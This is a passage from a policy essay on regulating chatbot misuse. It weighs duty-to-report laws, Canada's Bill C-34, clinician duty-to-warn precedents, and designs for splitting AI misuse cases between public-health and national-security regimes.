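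An accredited university could obtain the data behind a company's safety plan, but the bill excludes the most important records, users' conversations with chatbots. There is a good privacy reason for this exclusion, but it would rule out the case-control study unless Parliament let researchers read selected conversations under strict conditions, as hospitals do with medical records.

The bill has not become law. The House of Commons debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass. Most of the argument has been about a different part of the bill, which would keep under-16s off social media until platforms earn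 an exemption. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) quotes an opposition member who said that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. The police guidelines might not exist until 2028.

### Whether the law should require reports

In support of a duty to report, Giansante argues that companies set their own reporting thresholds and face no consequences when they get them wrong, so their incentives favour doing nothing. Canadian banks must report suspicious transactions, and health professionals also have reporting obligations. It seems odd that an AI company has no such duty when it sees signs of a possible shooting.

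A clear legal standard could protect companies too, because a developer that had followed it could at least show that it did what lawmakers asked. OpenAI is now in court defending a threshold it set itself, after eight people died.

Van Dort would copy American law on child sexual abuse material. Providers that learn of such material must report it to a tipline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Providers that fail to report it face heavy fines, but they have no duty to search for it. Under Van Dort's version, companies would send serious threats to a similar tipline, and experts would decide which ones the police should see. Europe's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to alert the authorities promptly when they find signs of a serious threat to life.

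Diab, a law professor, thinks the analogy fails because an abusive image is usually recognisable as one, whereas a threat has to be interpreted. Chatbots receive enormous amounts of violent language from novelists, gamers and people who are venting. A clinician assessing a threat can consider the person's history and access to weapons, while a chatbot company has only fragments of text. Under a legal duty to report, the company would report anything ambiguous. An Epoch Times article makes a similar complaint even about the current bill, arguing that vague obligations and large fines encourage companies to do too much.

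Experience with the child-abuse tipline supports Diab on this point. The tipline received more than 20 million reports in 2024, and police have complained for years that they cannot separate the urgent ones from the rest, even though child-abuse material is far easier to identify than a threat. Banks' suspicious-transaction reports have the same problem. False positives would make up an even larger share of reports about would-be killers, because such people are so rare.

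Diab also argues that a triage agency would not solve the underlying problem, since it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. But OpenAI was already scanning conversations in June 2025, without any legal duty, and a person had read Van Rootselaar's. A rule that applied only after a human reviewer had concluded that somebody might be killed would add little surveillance, but it would change who made the final decision.

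A reporting duty might, however, lead companies to avoid learning about misuse. If the duty begins when a reviewer reads a conversation, a cautious company could employ fewer reviewers. The opioid distributors did something similar with suspicious orders. So the duty would probably need to come with a minimum standard of review, which would revive Diab's worry about compulsory monitoring.

Diab also worries that people will stop confiding in chatbots. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may have told nobody else, and may stop typing if they expect the police to come. Diab prefers voluntary standards that police and mental-health experts help to write. Canada had roughly this arrangement after the shooting. Such standards depend on companies continuing to care once the lawsuits are over.

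### What happened when clinicians had a duty to warn

Rules for therapists offer a precedent. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a campus psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in her parents' lawsuit that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Most American states now require or permit therapists to give warnings. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1999 that public safety can override professional confidentiality when an identifiable person or group faces a clear, serious and imminent danger.

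OpenAI's 2025 threshold resembled these rules, but it may have suited a chatbot less well than a clinic. A company reading old conversations, unlike a therapist, can't ask whom the person means to hurt and when.

Even clinicians are not very good at predicting violence. In 1993 Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner followed psychiatric emergency patients for six months. Of the patients clinicians had judged likely to be violent, 53 percent were, compared with 36 percent of similar patients who had not worried them. The clinicians did better than chance, but they were wrong about nearly half the people they worried about, even though they had met them in person and violence was common in the group. A company's reviewers would be looking for something far rarer with far less information.

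Therapists also misunderstood the duty. Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch surveyed clinicians in several American cities and reported in 1984 that many thought the California ruling required them to warn the victim. It required only reasonable care, which might mean changing the treatment or arranging a hospital stay. Many clinicians outside California believed the ruling applied to them. Companies that have lawyers and face large fines would presumably be at least as cautious.

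The most worrying result comes from the economist Griffin Edwards, who in 2014 compared states that had adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5 percent. The suggested explanation is that patients stopped talking about violent thoughts, or therapists avoided patients who had them, so fewer dangerous people got treatment.

A change in what patients tell their therapists could not plausibly raise all homicides by 5 percent, because people with serious mental illness commit only about 4 percent of American violence and many of them never see a therapist. States may also have passed these laws when violence was already rising. The study is better read as failing to find any benefit, and as weak evidence of the harm that Diab predicts.

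Chatbot users could react more strongly than patients to the risk of being reported, because they can switch more easily. A patient who distrusts one therapist may have trouble finding another, but a user who fears a report can move to an open-weight model, where no company will offer a crisis line. But a chatbot may be the only confidant some people have, and they may keep using it even if they know the reporting rules.

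OpenAI changed its referral criteria and then announced the change publicly in a letter about a massacre. If users became less willing to mention violent thoughts afterwards, the company should be able to see a drop in such mentions in its existing records, after adjusting for new models and new users. A health agency would ask for that analysis before recommending a compulsory duty.

A public-health regime would also track the outcome of each referral. Bill C-34 would have operators count their notifications to the police, but they could not report whether officers found someone with a gun, a frightened teenager or a person writing fiction, because only the police would know. If the RCMP had to send those outcomes to the Commission, without names, officials could calculate within a few years what share of referrals had been worth making. Parliament could then consider the measured false-positive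 rate when deciding on a legal duty. No legislature had that figure when it wrote the rules for therapists.

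## Running both regimes on the same model

A developer under both regimes would still have one model, one set of users and one safety team. The same reviewer might read scam scripts and questions about nerve agents, and the developer would keep the evidence of both in the same logs. Officials from the two regimes would sometimes ask the safety team for incompatible things.

### Where the demands conflict

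Public-health officials would want developers to publish their data, while security officials would often want secrecy. In a letter of 9 September 2026, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition objected to a confidential process and asked President Trump to release the framework for reviewing frontier models under the June executive order. The coalition has a good case for publishing the procedure, because an attacker learns little from knowing who reviews a model and how long the review takes. The case for publishing the test questions is weaker, because they would show which abilities worry the government most.

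A developer can share incident data with both the public and the authorities. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the group's biological policy, praises Anthropic's September report for documenting what people had actually tried to do. He notes that the company also shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Anthropic could do both because it told the public only after it had shut down the operations described in the report.

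Counts of misuse cases are harder to publish than stories about them. Fraud cases would number in the thousands, so a monthly total would not help a fraudster. But if a developer reported two pathogen cases, a hostile laboratory that had used three accounts would know that at least one had escaped notice. Health statisticians have a similar problem with privacy, so the CDC's public database of deaths hides any count below ten to keep people from being identified. AI regulators could release small counts late or merge them into larger categories, and let an inspector with a security clearance check the original figures.

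The conflict over users' trust is harder. When six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The mention of the CIA might well deter someone from telling a hospital what a chatbot had suggested, much as the agency's ruse led some parents in Pakistan to stop vaccinating their children. Regulators could promise that whatever people tell a crisis service or a researcher stays there. But an absolute promise would keep a rare, genuine warning from anyone able to understand it, so regulators would need a few exceptions, announced in advance.

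The two regimes also conflict over classifiers. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day, 1 percent of them about biology or chemistry, and a classifier strict enough for pathogens wrongly blocks 5 percent of the harmless messages it checks. It would block about 50 million harmless messages a day if it checked everything, but about 500,000 if it checked only those on biology and chemistry. The narrower check would still block many nurses and students, but not people writing marketing emails. The developer would need another filter to identify the subject first, and a dangerous request that this filter missed would never reach the strict classifier.

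A shared classifier would also make experiments harder. To learn whether a safeguard against scams works, a public-health agency would want to remove it temporarily from a random group of accounts. No security agency would agree to do that with safeguards against pathogen misuse. If one classifier covered both, the security agency's objection would also stop the scam experiment, so separate classifiers are probably worth the extra cost.

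Reviewers' time is also limited. A developer that faced severe penalties for missing one pathogen request, but only had to keep its average rate of violent threats low, would put its best reviewers on pathogens. The account in the Tumbler Ridge case reached human reviewers months before the shooting. Under those incentives, a similar account might wait longer for review. Regulators could require a minimum number of reviewers for each kind of harm.

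### Whether small attempts rehearse large ones

Hersman and Nelson warn that people who use AI to plan a bombing or a chemical attack could be practising for a biological one. They add that AI can help such people get around export controls and hide their tracks, which would be useful for any kind of weapon. If they are right, splitting misuse policy by scale could mean missing this early warning. The public-health regime would add the small attempt to a monthly total, and the security agency would hear about the person only when the larger plan was under way.

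The Aum Shinrikyo case is the best historical support for this. In June 1994, nine months before the Tokyo subway attack, the cult released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. Investigators focused on a local man who had reported the attack and kept chemicals at home. By the end of that year, police had found traces of sarin by-products in soil near the cult's compound, but they did not raid it until two days after the subway attack.

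The same history fits the narrower claim less well. Aum turned to chemical weapons and made sarin after its attempts at biological weapons had failed. By Hersman and Nelson's own argument for separate tests, a person who has built a bomb has learned little about growing a virus. Practice in buying materials quietly and in finding out which requests a model refuses might carry over, as might a settled willingness to kill.

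Almost no one who tries to make a pipe bomb will ever attempt anything larger. Sending every such case to a security agency would overwhelm it and expose thousands of people to powers meant for spies and weapons programmes. The regimes would need a rule for identifying the few cases that should be transferred to the agency.

### A handover rule

Suppose there are 10,000 small weapons cases a year, and ten involve someone preparing for a far larger attack. One warning sign, such as asking for quantities that make no sense for the stated purpose, appears in half of those ten and in 1 percent of the others. A second sign, such as interest in several unrelated kinds of weapon, is equally informative and occurs independently of the first.

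| Rule | Cases handed over | Of the ten serious cases, number caught on average | Share of handovers that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over nothing | 0 | 0 | None |
| Require both signs | 3 or 4 | 2.5 | About 7 in 10 |
| Require either sign | About 206 | 7.5 | About 1 in 27 |
| Hand over everything | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Handing over a case when either sign appears looks best here, provided that a handover leads only to a careful review, since a small team could read 206 files a year. If a handover meant a raid, 26 innocent households for each serious case would be far too many, and officials should require both signs. Nobody has measured such signs in real cases, and they would probably overlap more than this example assumes, so officials would have to start with judgement and correct the rule as they learned the outcomes.

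The signs should show how large an event the person could cause. Besides quantities and a range of weapons, they could include methods of spreading an agent over a wide area, several accounts working together, unusual funding, or a match with existing intelligence. Nationality alone should not count. A credible attempt to make a pathogen that spreads between people should go straight to the security side, and an immediate threat to someone's life should go straight to the police, whichever regime has the case.

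Motive is also a poor test for deciding which regime should handle a case. Between 2019 and 2021, a school in the north of England referred a teenager, Axel Rudakubana, three times to Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, and officials closed the case each time. In July 2024 Rudakubana killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, and police later found that he had made ricin, a poison, at home. A 2025 official review concluded that Prevent had closed the case too early and given too much weight to the absence of a clear ideology. Under the two-regime proposal, the knife attack would belong to public health and the ricin might belong to national security.

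A small civilian desk, with staff from both regimes and clearances to see relevant intelligence, could decide whether a case moves to the national-security regime. Neither the developer nor the security agency should decide alone, because the developer has a commercial reason not to refer a customer and the agency gains powers with every case it accepts. The developer would first send the conversation without the user's name, and the desk would answer within a day and record its reasons. The desk could ask for the name only after it had accepted the case, and only where the law allowed disclosure. An inspector would check a sample of decisions, including cases the desk had turned down, because missed cases would otherwise go unnoticed.

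Cases would also need a way to return to the public-health side. A transfer could lapse after 90 days unless the desk renewed it on new evidence. The case would then go back with a short note, so that officials would see the earlier concern if the same person came to attention again. The security agency would seal whatever else it had collected. A yearly count of returned cases would show how often the handover rule had been wrong. If almost none came back, the desk might be choosing well, or the agency might be keeping cases it should return.

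Whole categories of risk should also be able to move between the two regimes. Once open-weight models can find serious software flaws, the adaptation buffer is over, and the main job becomes helping hospitals and small companies fix their systems and counting how many attacks succeed. Risks can also move from public health to national security if AI makes a familiar weapon much deadlier. Legislators or regulators should make these changes in public and give evidence that the danger has changed. The order that classified fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction came after two years of falling deaths.

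### Who could run each regime

In the United States, several bodies could run parts of the security regime, but hardly any have been given the public-health work. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and gave it unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified settings. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. These evaluations test what a model can do and don't measure how often people misuse it.

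In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report, Egan, Michaels and Withers propose making CAISI the lead federal agency on AI risks. They also want a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail, and a mechanism for reviewing incidents. A public-health regime could use incident reviews just as well, if officials looked at patterns of small incidents as well as single large ones.

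The White House Accord does little about misuse. Its signatories promised independent audits, internal controls and a board committee to review progress. The controls mostly involve tracking a model's capabilities and alignment and preventing models from breaking into computer systems, so they concern what models do on their own more than what users do with them. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Developers must hire outside auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Those auditors could check developers' false-positive rates and their figures on fraud or violent threats, but the audit standards would have to require it.

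That deadline came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced in October. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is not part of the project. Hospitals and utilities already deal with CISA over ransomware, a harm that falls between the two regimes. Duball also notes that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) off the list of agencies that would handle bad actors. The FTC collects reports of consumer fraud, and Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024. Both agencies would be obvious choices for counting and reducing diffuse harm.

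Hashim and colleagues compare three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating models and the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models. It would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

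These are mainly security bills. The July version of FRONTIER, in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk by the size of a single incident, much as California does. A regulator confined to that definition would see almost no fraud and few shootings. But none of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a state with incident reporting could still widen its definition of an incident to include smaller harms. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight of frontier models that includes such reporting.

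A bill introduced in July by Schiff and Republican Senator Jim Banks, with partners in the House, would help close a gap like one in the drug distributors' reporting. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), it would let AI developers share information about threats, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour. Developers could then notice someone who splits a task among several chatbots. But the bill targets national-security risks, so it may not help much against a fraudster who does the same.

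Britain comes closer to handling both kinds of harm in one place. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported concern that a narrower approach might leave out ethical questions such as bias, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. But it also created a criminal-misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and producing child sexual abuse images. The institute therefore studies both pathogens and everyday crime under a security label. It can advise companies but cannot make them change a safeguard.

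Canada would divide the work more cleanly if Parliament passed Bill C-34. The proposed Digital Safety Commission would oversee how chatbots handle violent and suicidal users, while the country's existing AI safety institute researches the risks of advanced models. The police would still learn of a dangerous user only if the company chose to report them, so neither body would do the job of the handover desk.

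A health agency could count small-scale harms without becoming an AI regulator. The CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System already combines death certificates with police and medical examiners' reports from every state. Officials could add a field recording whether investigators found that a chatbot helped. Researchers would then know what share of recorded violent deaths involved a chatbot, which they cannot learn from news reports. That figure would depend on police looking for such help, and the system would miss attacks that killed nobody. Data from poison centres and emergency departments could cover some of those.

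The CDC would be badly placed to do much more. It has no authority over AI companies and no particular skill with classifiers, and federal layoffs in April 2025 cut many of its violence-prevention staff. Congress has also discouraged the agency from studying guns, and could easily do the same with another contentious subject. The FTC or a state regulator could set the rules for developers, using the CDC's figures where they helped.

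### A threat fusion centre

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a new AI Threat Fusion Center for the most sensitive threats. The centre would permanently house the kind of security-cleared partnership that Hersman and Nelson had called for. It would run classified evaluations, assess whether publishing particular research would be dangerous, and send warnings in a crisis.

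Hersman argues that existing bodies can't do this. CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, can share information and expand unclassified testing, but they lack the legal authority, classified computers and cleared staff. Export law also makes it safer for companies to say nothing, because passing on weapons-related findings may expose them to penalties. Hersman would give companies legal protection when they share in good faith, and let them help govern the centre so that information flows both ways.

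To protect user trust, the proposal would have companies send only suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and answers, and evidence of foreign misuse, not identifiable user logs. Rules would bar officials from using the material to punish companies or bring criminal cases, and the centre would not collect foreign intelligence or do police work. It would model its legal authorities and its protections for Americans' data on those of the National Counterterrorism Center.

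Under those protections, if an analyst recognised the early stages of a chemical attack, the centre would not know whose conversation it was reading and could not pass the material to the police for a prosecution. The best fix would probably be for the centre to send the warning back to the developer, which could look up the account and make a referral under the ordinary rules for emergencies. That would keep the centre's firewall intact but leave the final decision with the company, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

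Hersman would also start with biology, because experts largely agree that AI-related biological risks are coming, and quickly add other subjects. This is a sensible way to get a new institution running, but until the centre expanded beyond biology, it would miss the chemical and explosive attempts that Hersman and Nelson think might be rehearsals.

The precedents are mixed. After September 2001, American states set up dozens of fusion centres to share information about terrorism. In 2012 Senate investigators examined 610 draft reports from them and found that federal officials had refused to publish nearly a third, some because they were useless and others because they might have violated people's privacy. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist plot. The National Counterterrorism Center, which brings intelligence together in one place, has done better, but it also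 failed to connect a Nigerian banker's warning about his son with other intelligence before the son tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009.

A centre limited to a few kinds of weapon would receive much less rubbish than the state centres did. Hersman's other problem, security clearances, may be harder to solve. Clearances are slow, and requiring them would shut out many foreign researchers, as it would under the NSA's ideas for cryptography. Hersman suggests "tear lines", where analysts write a less secret version of a report for wider use. A developer's classifier team might need only a short version describing which combination of requests to look for.

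### Three designs compared

Governments could keep the two regimes completely separate, run one regime with rules that get stricter as the harm gets more severe, or keep two regimes that receive cases through one reporting channel.

| | Two separate regimes | One regime graded by severity | One channel feeding two regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed signals | Most likely, where a small case hints at a large one | Unlikely at first, but small harms may lose attention over time | Unlikely if the channel has enough skilled readers |
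| Cost to users | Lowest surveillance, though two sets of rules may add refusals | Strict rules may spread to ordinary requests | More data in one place, but security powers reach few people |
| Accountability | Clear within each regime, poor at the boundary | One agency answers for everything, partly in secret | Clear if the channel records every decision |
| Speed | Fast for plain cases, slow for mixed ones | Fast once the agency exists | One extra step, except in emergencies |

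The best reason to keep the regimes separate is that separation limits the reach of security powers. A health agency could publish nearly everything, run trials and promise users that no intelligence service would see their conversations. It could also accept some failures without having to defend them to people who consider every failure a scandal. But a developer would receive two sets of instructions for one classifier and, in doubtful cases, would choose whichever regime suited it. One agency might mistake a plot like Aum's for a local poisoning while the other missed it entirely. Without a shared desk, the agencies would probably discover this only afterwards.

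A single graded regime would avoid those boundary disputes. It could follow Anderljung and Hazell's approach, with restrictions that tighten gradually from scam emails to nerve agents. Developers would deal with one regulator, and a reviewer who noticed a small case growing would only have to move it up a level. The Commerce Department regulator in the three bills could eventually run this regime if Congress also gave it authority over smaller harms.

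The danger is that the national-security regime would take over. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handles floods and hurricanes, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and many critics blamed the department's focus on terrorism for the poor response to Hurricane Katrina two years later. The agency had other problems, including inexperienced leaders. Still, officials who would lose their jobs over one pandemic, but not over another thousand frauds, will probably spend more on preventing pandemics. They would also find it convenient to apply secrecy rules written for pathogens to all their work.

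With a single reporting channel, developers would send all serious cases to one civilian desk, which would sort them by the handover rule. Its staff could see small attempts that two separate regimes might never compare, while security officials would see only the cases the desk passed on. The desk would also count misuse across developers, including misuse by people who moved to another chatbot after a refusal.

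Its weakness is that everything depends on the desk. Reports could overwhelm the staff, as has happened at the child-abuse tipline, and a database of alarming conversations from every major chatbot would tempt hackers and future governments. Users may not believe that a desk with cleared staff is separate from the agencies it talks to. A desk that decided within a day would be too slow for a shooting planned for that afternoon, so developers would need a direct line to the police.

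The shared channel seems the best of the three arrangements, as long as it receives only cases that a human reviewer has judged serious and deletes rejected cases after a fixed period, keeping anonymous totals and a short note where a second warning would matter. A government with little money or a poor record on surveillance would do better to keep the regimes separate and let staff in each ask the other about particular cases. Officials could test the choice cheaply before writing a law by giving reviewers a mixed file of old cases with the outcomes removed, including Southport and many that came to nothing. They could then compare how many dangerous cases and how many harmless people were flagged under each arrangement.
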